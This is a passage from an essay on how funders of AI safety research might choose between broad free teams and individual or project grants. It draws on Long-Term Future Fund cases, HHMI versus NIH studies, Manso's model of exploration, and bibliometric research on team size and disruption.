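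Kidd was also impressed by PIBBSS's record of recruiting experienced academics from outside computer science. One of them, Gabriel Weil, had worked on how tort law could make AI companies liable for harm. But Kidd gave only $25,000, the minimum the project would accept, partly because PIBBSS already had a large budget and his money would make less difference there. He hadn't examined how it chose applicants, and he worried that it was moving away from unusual ideas towards mainstream research.

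Nora Ammann, who co-founded PIBBSS and had led it until that year, explained the change in a reply. After its first two years, she was not entirely happy with the concrete research it had produced. She had seen many intriguing theories come to nothing because their authors never had to test them against a real system. She still wanted ambitious theory, but with more experiments to guide it. She thought roughly 10 to 15 percent of the fellows should do empirical work on machine learning. Another reader doubted that Darwin, Carnot or Shannon had depended on quick feedback from existing systems, which is a fair objection to requiring such feedback as a rule. Ammann's account still deserves some weight because she believed in exploration and had watched it closely for two years. Part of her solution was to put people with different skills in the same group, which separate stipends would not do.

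### The costs of working alone

The Long-Term Future Fund's managers had similar worries about isolation. Adam Gleave set a fairly high bar for funding long periods of independent research, because he thought it was hard to be productive alone. When the fund gave Adam Shimi $60,000 for a year, Gleave was reassured that Shimi had a doctorate and would get about an hour of mentoring a week from a researcher at MIRI.

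Eth discussed the problem in more detail when the fund gave Tegan McCaslin a third grant for independent research. A lone researcher can drift away from what the field needs without noticing, and may get little feedback on her projects or skills. Good work can also go unread if no organisation shares it. Eth saw no sign that McCaslin had drifted, but he thought her work had received less attention than it deserved, and he advised her to share unfinished work more widely.

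So individuals can drift too. The fund also topped up the stipend of an anonymous doctoral student, who planned to spend the money on things like a cleaner and quick meals so that he could work more. Gleave estimated that $20,000 a year would buy an extra two to eight hours of work a week, at $50 to $200 an hour. But the student had not yet worked directly on improving the long-term future, and Gleave saw about a 25 percent chance that he would not switch to such work within three years, in which case Gleave would regret the grant.

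Colleagues help less if none of them is experienced. The AI Safety Camp brings newcomers together to work on projects in teams. Habryka worried in 2019 that it gave them too little mentoring, and he still thought so after surveying some former participants in 2021. Some of them reported very substantial benefits, though, and nobody he contacted thought the camp had been much worse than what they would otherwise have done.

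Short grants are also insecure. In 2023 the fund put on hold roughly the bottom 40 percent of the grants that had cleared its higher bar, while it waited to see how much donors would give. One applicant wrote that they had waited four months for an answer despite sending two emails, and a manager apologised. The median response time over the previous period was 29 days. Long delays matter a great deal to someone who needs the money for rent, and a researcher with six months of funding may have to start looking for more after three. But repeated small grants let the fund see more of Turner's work before it committed $220,000. That arrangement suits a doctoral student with another income better than someone who has left a job.

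An individual's time isn't always cheap, either. In 2019 the Long-Term Future Fund expected $30,000 to support Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel for about a year and a half. By 2023 Habryka was using 30 percent below industry pay as a rough guide, and he thought self-employed people generally needed 20 to 40 percent more than employees to cover costs such as health insurance. Turner's $220,000 for a year is more than twice the cost of a researcher on the broad team in the invented example.

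Choosing individuals takes time as well. Ozzie Gooen, another guest manager of the fund, estimated that a typical $20,000 project might take ten hours to evaluate and a $4 million project easily more than 60. At ten hours each, evaluating enough $20,000 grants to spend $4 million would take 2,000 hours. A funder who supports individuals instead of a team has to do much of the choosing that the team's director would have done, and experienced evaluators are scarce.

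### What a team adds

Some teams add very little to the separate work of their members, and it seems right to value them as a set of individual researchers. When the Long-Term Future Fund considered Rethink Priorities, a research organisation with a new group working on the long-term future, Asya Bergal noted that the group's topics were fairly disparate, so she assessed it much as she would several independent researchers. The fund gave $70,000, a quarter of what Rethink Priorities had asked for.

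The invented example can show how much colleagues might add. If all ten members of a free team move to the two good questions after a year, the foundation gets 22 useful researcher-years out of 30. Suppose the foundation instead funds the ten separately, with the same freedom, and they never hear about each other's work. After a year, each of the eight with a dead question picks a new one, with the same one in five chance that it is good, and those who pick badly try again a year later. On average that gives 2 useful researcher-years in the first year, 3.6 in the second and about 4.9 in the third, or about 10.5 in all. The team's extra 11.5 come from its members knowing which of their colleagues' questions are worth joining.

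Suppose also that a team's overheads are high enough that the same $3 million would pay for thirteen people working separately. They would produce about 13.6 useful researcher-years, still well below the team's 22. But if the team's subjects are so far apart that nobody can take up a colleague's question, its members also have to pick new questions blindly. The team then produces 10.5, and the foundation should have funded the thirteen individuals. The thirteen also produce more, 7.8 researcher-years to the team's 6, if everyone stays on their first question whatever happens.

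The real gap is probably smaller, because people funded separately read each other's papers and can rent desks in the same office. A funder could pay for the office and get some of the benefit of a team without creating one. But sharing an office doesn't easily give people a reason to make their work fit together. Most of the posts by Manheim and colleagues have one to three authors, so separate grants could have paid for much of the writing, but the map required those authors to agree on how each part affected the others.

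## Freedom against specified projects in biomedicine

None of the AI safety cases so far compares researchers who were free to choose their own work with similar researchers who had to follow a plan. Biomedical research offers a close comparison, because two large American funders have paid for the same kind of laboratory science on very different terms.

The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest public funder, mostly pays for projects that applicants have described in advance, most commonly through a grant called the R01. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute (HHMI), a private non-profit, appoints scientists as "investigators" and lets them decide what to study, an approach it calls "people, not projects". *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) tests whether scientists did more original work after HHMI appointed them than similar scientists did with NIH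 funding.

### The two sets of terms

| | NIH R01 grant | HHMI appointment |
|---|---|---|
| What the money supports | A specific project | A person |
| Length | Usually three to five years | Usually five years, typically renewed at least once |
| Changing direction | Limited until the next application | At any time |
| Renewal | Long list of achievements; at least three months | Five papers, a short proposal and an oral defence; six weeks |
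| If renewal fails | The money stops | The money tapers off over two years |
| Feedback | Reviewers' comments, of varying quality | Detailed criticism from leading scientists, and yearly meetings |

Universities nominated scientists for a small number of places at HHMI, and scientists could not apply directly. A jury looked for people who already had their own research agenda and at least one important paper without their former supervisor's name on it. The scientists it chose stayed at their universities, where they typically led 10 to 25 students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians.

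HHMI's first review was lenient. Investigators believed the reviewers mainly wanted to see new projects with uncertain payoffs, and the records support this, since a scientist's output made no clear difference to the result. The second review was stricter. About 15 percent of investigators lost their appointment at the first review and 28 percent of the rest at the second, so about three in five passed both. At the second review, each additional paper among the most cited 1 percent in the life sciences raised the chance of renewal by about 5 percentage points, roughly twice as much as an additional paper of any kind.

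NIH's terms were less rigid in practice than they look in the table. In 1980 Mario Capecchi, a scientist at the University of Utah, applied for a grant to cover three projects. The reviewers liked two of them but thought the third, a way of altering chosen genes in mammalian cells, had almost no chance of working. NIH funded him but strongly advised him to drop the third. He put nearly all his effort into it, and four years later the reviewers wrote, "We are glad that you didn't follow our advice." In 2007 he shared a Nobel Prize for the work. Still, he believed that he would have lost his funding if he had failed to get strong results in time.

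### Finding similar scientists

HHMI investigators were exceptional when HHMI chose them, so comparing them with ordinary grant holders would be weak evidence about the effect of freedom. The best comparison would have been with people who narrowly missed an appointment, but Azoulay and colleagues had no list of them. Instead, they used winners of five prestigious early-career prizes, who worked in the same fields and depended largely on NIH funding.

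There were 73 investigators, appointed between 1993 and 1995, and 393 prize winners. The investigators had stronger publication records before their appointments, averaging 8.5 papers each in the most cited 1 percent, compared with 3.7 for the prize winners.

The economists corrected for this in two ways. They first estimated each scientist's chance of an HHMI appointment from his or her papers, NIH funding, sex, type of laboratory and other characteristics. They then gave each prize winner a weight proportional to

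p / (1 − p)

where p is that estimated chance. A prize winner with a 50 percent chance gets a weight of 1, and one with a 10 percent chance gets about 0.11. The scientists who looked most like investigators thus dominate the comparison group. The economists left out four investigators whose records no prize winner could match and 45 prize winners who had hardly any chance of appointment. This left 69 investigators and 348 prize winners.

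They also compared changes instead of levels. A lasting difference in talent between a scientist and her peers cancels out, because it is present both before and after the appointment. The method cannot remove a difference that was about to appear. If the HHMI jury was good at spotting people who were about to try something new, those people might have done so without the appointment.

### Breakthroughs, failures and new topics

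The preferred estimates combine both corrections:

| Papers | Estimated effect of an HHMI appointment |
|---|---|
| All papers | +39% |
| Most cited 25% | +31% |
| Most cited 5% | +55% |
| Most cited 1% | +97% |

The effect is largest for the most cited papers, as one would expect if investigators were taking more risks. If so, they should also have failed more often. To check, the economists took each scientist's least cited paper from before the appointment period and counted the later papers that did even worse. Investigators published about 35 percent more of these "flops".

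This result is important because it is hard to explain by HHMI merely having picked brilliant people. But it is less secure than the results on highly cited papers. The estimate uses the weights without the before-and-after comparison, and the raw averages are almost the same, at 3.5 flops per investigator and 3.4 per prize winner. The difference appears only after adjusting for factors such as how low each scientist's earlier bar was. The number of papers in the least cited quarter of the whole field also seemed to rise, but too few papers fell there to be sure.

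Investigators also changed research direction more than the prize winners did. The keywords on their papers from before and after appointment overlapped about 10 percent less, and a wider range of journals cited their work. Their keywords were also newer to science, but the difference was small and not clear in every version of the analysis.

The two groups published at about the same rate for about three years after appointment, and the investigators pulled ahead only after four or five years. A funder who compared them at the end of a three-year grant would have found no benefit from freedom. Open Philanthropy assessed the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants after only a year and a half.

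### What else could explain the difference

HHMI investigators had more money than scientists on NIH grants but did not publish more papers per dollar. This is a serious limitation for a foundation with a fixed budget of $3 million, because the 39 percent increase does not mean 39 percent more research for the same price. Azoulay and colleagues reply that output per dollar is a poor measure if good ideas are scarce and money produces few extra ones. They also point out that money alone would not obviously make people change topics.

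Better students may also have helped. The 73 investigators trained 83 people who later won one of the five early-career prizes, an average of 1.1 each, while the prize winners in the comparison group trained an average of 0.2. Talented young scientists who like risky work probably seek out HHMI laboratories. If so, part of the apparent effect of freedom on an investigator comes from the people who joined the laboratory, though freedom may have attracted them.

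Even if the appointments caused the whole difference, it is hard to tell which of their features mattered, because HHMI offered more money, longer terms, better feedback and fewer restrictions all at once. Myers and Tham make this objection in *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) and add that the results may not generalise to other scientists. Azoulay and colleagues largely accept the second point. They studied people of exceptional promise, and they don't know whether HHMI's expensive reviews would stay as good if the programme grew.

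### When trying something new pays

*Motivating Innovation* (Manso, 2011) uses a formal model to explain why terms like HHMI's might work. In each of two periods, a researcher chooses between a familiar method with a known chance of success and a new one with an unknown chance. Trying the new method will probably bring less success at first, but the researcher learns whether it is worth keeping.

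An invented example shows how this works. A known method succeeds half the time. A new method is good with probability 0.4, in which case it succeeds 90 percent of the time, and otherwise it is bad and succeeds 10 percent of the time. The chance that its first trial succeeds is

0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.42

A funder who judges one period at a time will reject it, since 0.42 is less than 0.5. But the trial also provides information. After a success, the chance that the method is good rises from 0.40 to 0.36 / 0.42, or about 0.86, and the chance that it succeeds again is about 0.79. After a failure, the chance that it succeeds next time is only about 0.16. The sensible plan is therefore to try it once, keep it after a success and return to the known method after a failure. Over two periods, the expected number of successes is

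0.42 + (0.42 × 0.79) + (0.58 × 0.50) = 0.42 + 0.33 + 0.29 = 1.04

compared with 1.00 for using the known method twice. Over five periods, each of the last four is worth 0.33 + 0.29 = 0.62, so the total is 2.90 compared with 2.50. A longer horizon helps because the researcher pays for the trial once and uses what it taught for longer.

For two periods, Manso gives a general condition. Let p be the known method's chance of success, e the new method's chance on its first trial, and q its chance after one success. Exploring is worthwhile when

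e ≥ p − p(q − p) / (1 + q − p)

With p = 0.5 and q = 0.79, the right-hand side is about 0.39, so the researcher should accept a chance of success in the first period that is up to 11 percentage points lower in return for the information.

This gain depends on the researcher being able to switch methods. In an appendix, Azoulay and colleagues extend the model to a funder who requires the researcher to name one method and use it throughout. A researcher who names the new method then expects 0.84 successes over two periods and 2.10 over five, both fewer than with the known method. A longer grant does not help, because a researcher who learns that the method is bad still has to continue with it. A three-year project with a fixed protocol can therefore discourage exploration just as much as a one-year project does.

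The researcher also needs funding that continues after a failure. If the funder ends the grant after a failed first period, the known method gives 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.75 expected successes, and the new one gives 0.42 + 0.33 = 0.75. The new method loses its advantage, which came entirely from the second chance a researcher gets after trying it and failing.

### How many idle teams it takes

So far the example favours the defenders of broad teams, but it assumes that every team works. Manso's model also allows a researcher to shirk, doing neither kind of work. Suppose that some free teams produce nothing, while every team with a specified project does what it promised and uses the known method. Over two periods, free teams lose their advantage if about 4 percent of them are idle, since 0.96 × 1.04 is about 1.00. Over five periods, the threshold is about 14 percent.

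The critic and the defender could agree on all of this arithmetic and still disagree about the grant. The defender thinks the new approaches are promising and few researchers waste their freedom, while the critic thinks more than one team in seven will waste it. About 13 percent of the early Long-Term Future Fund grants that Nuño Sempere assessed had failed, but that figure doesn't settle the disagreement, because the 2.90 already includes honest attempts that fail. The relevant figure is the additional share of teams that do nothing because nobody has told them what to do.

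The result also depends on how promising the new method is. If its chance of being good is 0.3 instead of 0.4, exploring yields 0.92 successes over two periods, which is worse than the known method even with no idle teams. Over five periods it yields 2.66, and the gain disappears if 6 percent of teams are idle. So a funder who thinks most untested ideas in AI safety are hopeless should want more control than one who thinks two in five are good.

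Manso notes that a team should be more willing to explore than a person working alone, because everyone can use what one member discovers. Suppose one member of a ten-person team tries a new method in the first period while the other nine use the known one, and all ten adopt the new method if it succeeds. The expected number of successes over two periods is 11.12, compared with 10.00 if nobody explores. The advantage would then disappear if 10 percent of such teams were idle, rather than 4 percent. This applies only if all the members can use the same method, which they usually can't in a team that covers both chip exports and image recognition.

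Manso addresses idleness by treating early results differently from late ones. The best contract for exploration tolerates or even rewards early failure, and pays well for later success. The funder also has to commit for the long term and give the researcher feedback along the way, so that she does not spend years on a bad idea. The threat of dismissal can help or hurt, because it discourages idling but also encourages people to stick to what is known. HHMI's lenient first review and strict second review are close to what Manso recommends, while free time with no later judgment tolerates early failure but lacks the reward for later success.

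### An experiment with lemonade stands

Scientists and funders choose each other, so it is hard to isolate the effect of a contract. Ederer and Manso (2013), in *Is Pay for Performance Detrimental to Innovation?*, avoided this problem by assigning contracts at random in a laboratory. Each participant ran a computerised lemonade stand for 20 periods and chose its location, price and recipe. A letter from the previous manager described a strategy that worked fairly well in the business district. The best location was the school, but it needed a very different recipe and a lower price, so participants who moved there usually had to experiment before they did better.

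The first three groups had about 50 people each, and differed only in how the experimenters paid them:

| Contract | Sold at the school in the last period | Average profit per period |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed wage | 60% | 102 francs |
| Half the profits from all 20 periods | 40% | 96 francs |
| Half the profits from the last 10 periods only | 80% | 111 francs |

(The francs were experimental money, worth a cent each.)

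People on the second contract mostly adjusted the old manager's recipe, because every failed experiment cost them money. Those on the third could experiment for ten periods without losing anything, and they had a reason to find something good by the end of that time.

The fixed wage is the closest of the three to free time. People on it lost no money by exploring, and they found the school more often than people who earned a share of all the profits, although the statistical evidence for that difference is weak. But they put in less effort. They spent an average of 24 seconds on each decision and 55 percent kept careful notes, compared with 31 seconds and 82 percent in the third group. Many said afterwards that they had tried to spend as little time and effort as possible because their results did not affect their pay.

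This supports part of what each side says about broad teams. Freedom followed by a test worked best. Researchers explored more when they were free from immediate judgment than when they were judged constantly, but freedom from all judgment also led to slack.

Ederer and Manso then gave two more groups the third contract, but told them the experiment would end early if their profits in the first ten periods fell below a threshold. In the first group, only 45 percent of those who got past the threshold finished at the school. In the second, which was also promised a small payment if the experiment ended early, the figure was 65 percent. HHMI's two years of declining funding might have a similar effect to that payment. The threat of early termination was especially harmful because participants could meet the threshold by following the old manager's advice. A funder creates the same problem by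 setting milestones that only conventional work can reliably meet.

An hour with a lemonade stand is very different from a career in research. Participants earned an average of $24 and had no particular reason to care about lemonade. Some people on the fixed wage worked hard anyway. People in that group tended to record either all their choices or none, and those who made more effort also achieved higher maximum profits. If people who apply to work on AI risk mostly resemble the ones who kept records, the critic has less reason to worry about idleness. It seems likely that many do, but the experiment can't show how many.

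### Longer grants and more flexible ones

Later research suggests that making a grant longer does little by itself. Myers and Tham asked American professors what they would do with a hypothetical grant, and varied its size and length at random. Longer grants made tenured professors more willing to take risks, but not those without tenure. Realistic changes in a grant's size or length, such as 15 to 30 percent, altered the chance that a professor would choose a given strategy by only 1 or 2 percentage points.

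The professors also cared much more about a grant's size than its length. On average they would give up about $50,000 for an extra year. The median grant at their universities was $300,000 for three years, so that is about a sixth of the money for a third more time. HHMI has since extended its terms from five years to seven so that researchers can take more risk, but judging by these results, the two extra years may make little difference.

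This evidence counts against long grants more than against unrestricted ones. Every hypothetical grant in the survey let the professor work on any project, so the survey did not compare unrestricted grants with restricted ones. Professors may also act differently with a real grant than their answers about a hypothetical one suggest.

The finding about tenure is worrying for AI safety, where many people live on stipends of a year or less. A longer stipend might not make them bolder if they still have to look for a job when it ends. But *The geography of novel and atypical research*, a 2025 paper, describes a study in which Veugelers and colleagues compared winners of European Research Council grants with unsuccessful applicants. Early-career winners became more likely to do risky research, but established scientists did not. The two results do not directly contradict each other, because the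 survey varied the length of a grant and the European study measured the effect of winning one. A large grant may give early-career scientists some of the security that tenure provides.

NIH has tried a more flexible grant of its own, the Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA). The National Institute of General Medical Sciences (NIGMS), which runs it, hopes that stability and flexibility will lead to more breakthroughs, according to its *Maximizing Investigators' Research Award (MIRA) (R35)*. Grants generally last five years and can cover an investigator's whole programme in the institute's field. The American Society for Cell Biology's *MIRA at three years* explains that applicants, unlike those for an R01, do not list specific aims. They describe the questions they want to explore and why they are the right people to explore them, and reviewers judge the importance of the questions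 and the applicants' records.

In exchange for this flexibility, MIRA holders must spend at least 51 percent of their research effort on the funded work and give up most other grants from the same institute. Their total funding also falls by about 12 percent on average, according to *NIH funds more long term grants*, from the Association of American Medical Colleges. But a scientist whose renewal goes badly may get a smaller grant instead of none, and can then shrink the laboratory rather than close it.

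The evidence on whether MIRA works is thin. The Good Science Project, which campaigns for changes to science funding, cites unpublished figures that the institute's director presented in 2022, in which MIRA holders had "slightly higher productivity and citations" than comparable scientists with R01s. If they did so with 12 percent less money, that would be a better result per dollar than HHMI's. But scientists choose whether to apply for MIRA, and it is unclear how the institute decided who was comparable. The Good Science Project also argues that papers and citations are the wrong measure, and that the real test is whether unusual discoveries become more common over 20 years. That may be right, but such a test can't guide funding decisions in the meantime.

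### Do reviewers punish risk?

A funder could keep specified projects and ask reviewers to favour bold ones, but recent evidence suggests that reviewers find this difficult. Azoulay and Greenblatt (2025), in *Does Peer Review Penalize Scientific Risk Taking?*, studied renewals of more than 100,000 R01 grants between 1980 and 2015. They measured risk by whether the work had extreme results, disrupted earlier research, moved away from the scientist's previous topics, or stood out from the rest of the field. By all four measures, NIH renewed riskier grants at markedly lower rates, even after the economists adjusted for differences between scientists, institutions and grants. The penalty was larger for new investigators.

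The penalty for changing topics gives scientists another reason to relabel their work. A funder who wants people to enter AI safety from other fields needs them to change topics, which NIH's reviewers seem to have penalised.

A lower renewal rate isn't proof of a mistake, since some risky projects should end. The economists also studied decisions NIH had already made rather than running an experiment. In a 2023 proposal for Brookings, a research organisation in Washington, Azoulay suggested four randomised trials of ways to reduce the penalty. Such trials could show whether reviewers can learn to judge risk better or whether the funder has to take some decisions away from them.

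There are signs of the same problem in Europe. *The geography of novel and atypical research* also describes a Swiss programme in which scientists with more novel work received lower ratings and were less likely to win funding. The essay *When Excellence Stops Producing Knowledge* (2026) argues that successful proposals become templates for later ones, and that research shifts over time towards what applicants can credibly promise. Its argument is based on experience of European programmes rather than measurement, but it is consistent with the NIH data.

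### How well this applies to AI risk

The best evidence for research freedom comes from biomedicine, but the researchers studied were very different from the ten-person team with a vague plan. The HHMI investigators had published an average of 33 papers each and had already run laboratories, whereas the team's director has yet to hire most of its members. Someone like Alex Turner, who got his largest grant after several years of visible results, would be a closer match in AI safety.

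HHMI also gave the freedom to the head of a laboratory. The 10 to 25 people who worked there presumably had much less, since most were students, postdoctoral researchers and technicians whose work the head directed. The HHMI results therefore provide little evidence about a broad team in which all ten members choose their own topics.

The subject was also clear. Investigators could change methods, organisms or diseases, and one described moving from Huntington's disease to autism. HHMI lost nothing by this, because it wanted discoveries anywhere in biomedicine. In Manso's model, too, a success counts whatever its subject. A donor who cares only about long-term AI risk would have to count teams doing brilliant work on the wrong subject as idle, which makes the 14 percent figure much easier to reach.

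The model also assumes that researchers can tell whether a trial has succeeded, which people working on AI risk often can't. If the researcher in the example misreads the first result one time in eight, and so sometimes keeps a bad method or drops a good one, the gain from exploring over two periods disappears. Over five periods, it disappears when the researcher misreads the result nearly one time in three. Laboratory researchers who can see whether a gene has changed may well misread results less often than that, but a newcomer writing about AI governance strategy might not. Feedback from experienced people is therefore more important in AI safety than in biomedicine, and harder to get.

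Finally, HHMI checked what its investigators did with their freedom. More than a quarter of those who reached the second review lost their appointments, whereas Open Philanthropy gave MIRI new money well before its three-year grant ran out. AI safety funders could copy HHMI's review without asking for a research plan. They could promise five years of funding, use the first review mainly to give advice, and at the second ask for the researcher's five best pieces of work and have outsiders ask questions about them. Finding those outsiders would be difficult. HHMI kept its own investigators off the panels and could still fill them with members of the national academies, but AI safety is a much smaller field, where the people best able to judge a researcher's work are often colleagues, friends or previous funders.

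## Large and small teams in science

The biomedical studies compared scientists who had different amounts of freedom, so they don't help much with a funder's choice between one team of ten and ten people working separately. Other researchers have studied team size directly, mostly by counting each scientific paper's authors and looking at how later papers cite it.

In most of these studies, a "team" is the list of authors on one paper, which may be very different from the group of people on one grant. Ten researchers who work in the same corridor but each write alone are counted as ten one-person teams.

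### What small and large teams produce

Wu, Wang and Evans (2017) compared more than 50 million papers, patents and software projects from 1954 to 2014 to see whether each had disrupted its field, by drawing attention away from the earlier work it built on, or developed existing ideas. Their preprint is titled *Large Teams Have Developed Science and Technology; Small Teams Have Disrupted It*, and *Nature* published the study in 2019.

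Citation counts don't show whether later papers cite a paper alone or together with the work it built on. Wu and colleagues compare two physics papers with similar numbers of citations. Bak and colleagues introduced a model of "self-organized criticality", and most papers that cite theirs don't cite its references. Davis and colleagues reported a Bose–Einstein condensate, an unusual state of very cold matter, in sodium, and later papers almost always cite their paper together with the work that came before it.

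To measure the difference, Wu and colleagues used the disruption index:

D = (a − b) / (a + b + c)

Here a is the number of later papers that cite the work but none of its references, b is the number that cite the work and at least one of its references, and c is the number that cite at least one of its references but not the work. The index runs from −1 for work that only develops earlier ideas to 1 for work that completely eclipses them.

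Suppose six later papers cite a study but nothing on its reference list, two cite both the study and something on the list, and four cite something on the list but not the study. Then D = (6 − 2) / (6 + 2 + 4) = 0.33. That would be a very high score, because most papers score close to zero.

As team size rose from one to fifty, disruption fell by 70 percent for papers, 30 percent for patents and 50 percent for software. Solo authors were as likely as teams of five to write one of the most cited 5 percent of papers, but 72 percent more likely to write one of the most disruptive 5 percent. Teams of ten were 50 percent more likely to write a highly cited paper, but their papers were rarely among the most disruptive. Small teams also drew on older and less popular work and waited longer for recognition.

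The pattern did not hold consistently in engineering and computer science. Researchers in those fields publish mainly at conferences, and the data covered only journals. This gap matters to AI safety funders because much of the technical work is in computer science.

People often expect broad teams to be good at connecting distant subjects. Wu and colleagues found that surprising combinations of ideas from different journals became more common as teams grew to between eight and ten members, then less common, and eventually rarer than among solo authors. The ten-person team in the invented example would be about the best size for this, if all ten wrote papers together.

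Wu and colleagues also looked at papers from 2008 to 2012 whose authors acknowledged funding from large government agencies. Among these, small teams were just as likely as large ones to develop existing ideas instead of disrupting them. The cause could be cautious reviewers, applicants who expect cautious reviewers, or the need to carry out the proposal that was funded. If the last explanation is right, a small team's advantage depends on being free to change direction. A foundation that replaced the broad team with ten small projects on fixed questions might then not get the disruptive work it hoped for from small teams.

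### Problems with the index

Small and large teams tend to work on different kinds of problem, which could explain the results even if team size has no effect. One person can write a review article, but a massive experiment may need a whole community. To allow for this, Wu and colleagues compared papers by the same scientist and adjusted for the papers' subjects. Nearly two thirds of the difference remained. These adjustments would probably still miss some differences between problems, because a scientist might choose one colleague for a speculative idea and twenty for an expensive experiment in the same subject.

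A second criticism is that the disruption index falls over time for reasons unrelated to innovation (Petersen, Arroyave and Pammolli, 2024, *The disruption index suffers from citation inflation*). Scientists publish more papers each year, and each paper cites more references. The average article in *Nature* had 7 references in 1970 and 51 in 2020.

Suppose the study in the example had listed ten more references. One of the six papers counted as citing only the study also cites one of these, so a falls to 5 and b rises to 3. Eight other papers cite the new references but not the study, so c rises to 12. The index drops from 0.33 to (5 − 3) / 20 = 0.10, although the study's findings are the same. Reference lists and teams have both grown over the decades, so larger teams would look less disruptive even if their size made no difference.

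Petersen and colleagues analysed 7.8 million articles from 1995 to 2015 and tried to correct for this. They found that team size had a very small effect, which changed from negative to positive at eight co-authors. They also objected that most of the original study's results use percentile ranks. When most scores are close to zero, a tiny change can move a paper far up or down the ranking. The 70 percent fall may therefore reflect only a slight difference in how later researchers used the papers.

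Lin, Li and Wu (2025) replied in *Team Size and Its Negative Impact on the Disruption Index* that five years, the period over which Petersen's group had counted citations, was too short because small teams' papers often attract attention late. They reproduced the positive effect at five years, but it became negative when they allowed ten years or more. The same change appeared when they followed one set of 676,831 papers from 2005, so it did not come from comparing different papers. This is a good answer about the direction of the effect, but it doesn't show that the effect is large.

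Missing data can also distort the index. If a database has lost the reference list of the study in the example, all eight papers that cite the study appear to cite none of its references. The index is then 8 / 8 = 1, the highest possible score. In a preprint, *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, Vincent Holst and others argue that such records explain a widely reported decline in disruption since the 1950s. Park, Leahey and Funk (2025) defended their finding of a decline in *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*, saying that it persisted when they left these records out and that a fifth of the critics' sample was not research, including 456 *For Dummies* guides.

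According to INSEAD, Park's business school, *Nature* published both sides of the dispute on August 12, 2026. By then Holst and his colleagues had a milder title, saying that the artefacts "can partially drive" the decline, as their university reports (VUB, 2026). The dispute is about change over time, but it also matters for team size. If old records are the most likely to lack references, and old papers have fewer authors, missing data will make small teams look disruptive.

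### A small effect, and a new dispute about its direction

An analyst could get almost any answer by choosing among so many possible corrections. Leibel and Bornmann (2025), in *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics*, therefore ran 320 versions of the analysis on the same 108,322 papers from 2000 to 2005. They included only papers whose references were all in the database, which largely removes the problem of missing reference lists. Larger teams were clearly less disruptive in 222 versions and clearly more disruptive in 38. The other 60 showed no clear effect.

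Leibel and Bornmann then excluded versions that left out differences between authors or how often later papers cited the work, and versions that stopped counting after five years. That left 60 versions they considered equally reasonable. Larger teams were clearly less disruptive in 58 of these and clearly more disruptive in none.

However, the average effect of team size on disruption was tiny. Each additional author lowered a paper's disruption score by 0.0091 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much scores typically vary between papers). If the effect is the same at every size, a team of ten scores 9 × 0.0091 = 0.08 standard deviations below a solo author. The gap between an average author and one in the top tenth for disruption is 0.30 standard deviations, nearly four times as much. A funder who wants disruptive work would do better to spend time choosing people than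 choosing team sizes. Leibel and Bornmann conclude that in practice small and large teams contribute about equally to both kinds of work.

Their estimate assumes that the index measures disruption, which some researchers deny. In *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation*, Larrègue and Gingras (2026) object to its use in a study of ageing scientists. In October 2026, Huang and Xie went further in *Large scientific teams are more, not less, disruptive*, claiming that a better measure reverses the result.

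Huang and Xie first showed that larger teams cite more references. They then randomly deleted references from papers with several authors until the reference lists were about as long as those in solo-authored papers. When they recalculated the index, it rose with team size instead of falling. Deleting references also changes which earlier papers the calculation includes, so they treat this as a check on the index, not as proof that bigger teams cause more disruption.

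Their own measure compares a paper with each of its references separately and averages the scores, so a longer reference list does not in itself lower the result. The average rises from 0.19 for solo authors to 0.25 for teams of ten or more. They tested the measure on 1,469 papers that had won a major prize or similar recognition. Given a random recognised paper and a random ordinary one, the new measure ranks the recognised paper higher 94 to 98 percent of the time, depending on the award, compared with 26 to 79 percent for the old index.

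Lin, Yang and Wu (2026) replied in the same month with *Large Teams Consistently Develop Science*. They point out that a prize shows that work was important, and work that develops earlier ideas can be important too. For example, Davis and colleagues' paper on sodium won a Nobel Prize for extending an earlier discovery. It scores −0.55 on the old index but +0.61 on the new measure. Of 107 Nobel-winning papers that score below zero on the old index, 106 score above zero on the new one.

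The reason is partly arithmetical. Suppose 100 later papers cite a study, but only 40 papers have ever cited one particular reference in it. At most 40 of the 100 can cite both, so at least 60 cite the study without that reference, and the score for the pair must be positive. Most papers cite a few famous works and many obscure ones, and the obscure ones raise the average score even if the study mainly developed the famous ones.

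This seems a serious flaw in a measure that is supposed to settle whether large teams develop or disrupt earlier work. In their reply, Lin and colleagues compared papers with equal numbers of references and found that those with several authors were still more likely to be among the 5 percent that most strongly develop earlier work. That supports the claim about large teams, but it doesn't test whether small teams disrupt. The two sides also disagree about whether the old index falls as reference lists get longer, which an independent researcher should be able to check.

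### Returns to larger grants and groups

Funders also want to know whether doubling funding doubles research output. In *Big Science vs. Little Science*, Fortin and Currie (2013) studied university researchers in three disciplines who held grants from Canada's Natural Sciences and Engineering Research Council. For a four-year period, they counted each researcher's papers, total citations, highly cited papers, and citations to the most cited paper.

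Researchers with more money did slightly better, but the gains generally shrank as grants grew, so large grants had less impact per dollar. Researchers who also had money from a second federal council were no more productive than those without it. Mongeon, Brodeur and colleagues (2016) reached a similar conclusion in *Concentration of research funding leads to decreasing marginal returns*.

As a hypothetical example of shrinking gains, doubling a $300,000 grant might raise its output by 60 percent. The resulting $600,000 grant would produce 1.6 times as much as the original, while two separate $300,000 grants would produce twice as much.

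Group size shows the same pattern. Cook, Grange and Eyre-Walker (2015), in *Research groups*, used data on 398 leaders of life science groups in the United Kingdom. Larger groups published more papers, but doubling a group's size less than doubled its output. Size was extremely weakly related to citations and journal standing. Cook and colleagues concluded that funders would get more by paying for more leaders with small groups, unless a student or postdoctoral researcher costs less than a fifth as much as a leader.

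These studies did not assign money or staff at random. Funders presumably give more to people they expect to do well, which should make large grants and groups look better than they are, so the weak results are more striking. But counting a group's own papers and citations misses some of what large sums can buy, such as a database that other groups use. *Alternative models of funding curiosity-driven research* (2025) lists telescopes, supercomputers and particle accelerators among the reasons for concentrating money. Some scientists also argue that small groups lack the critical mass for useful interaction.

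The critical mass for a research group may be quite small. *Size, Accumulation and Performance for Research Grants* reports that the usual estimate is five to eight people, and that there is no conclusive evidence that larger groups are more efficient. It cites a Norwegian study of microbiologists that found no relationship between group size and productivity.

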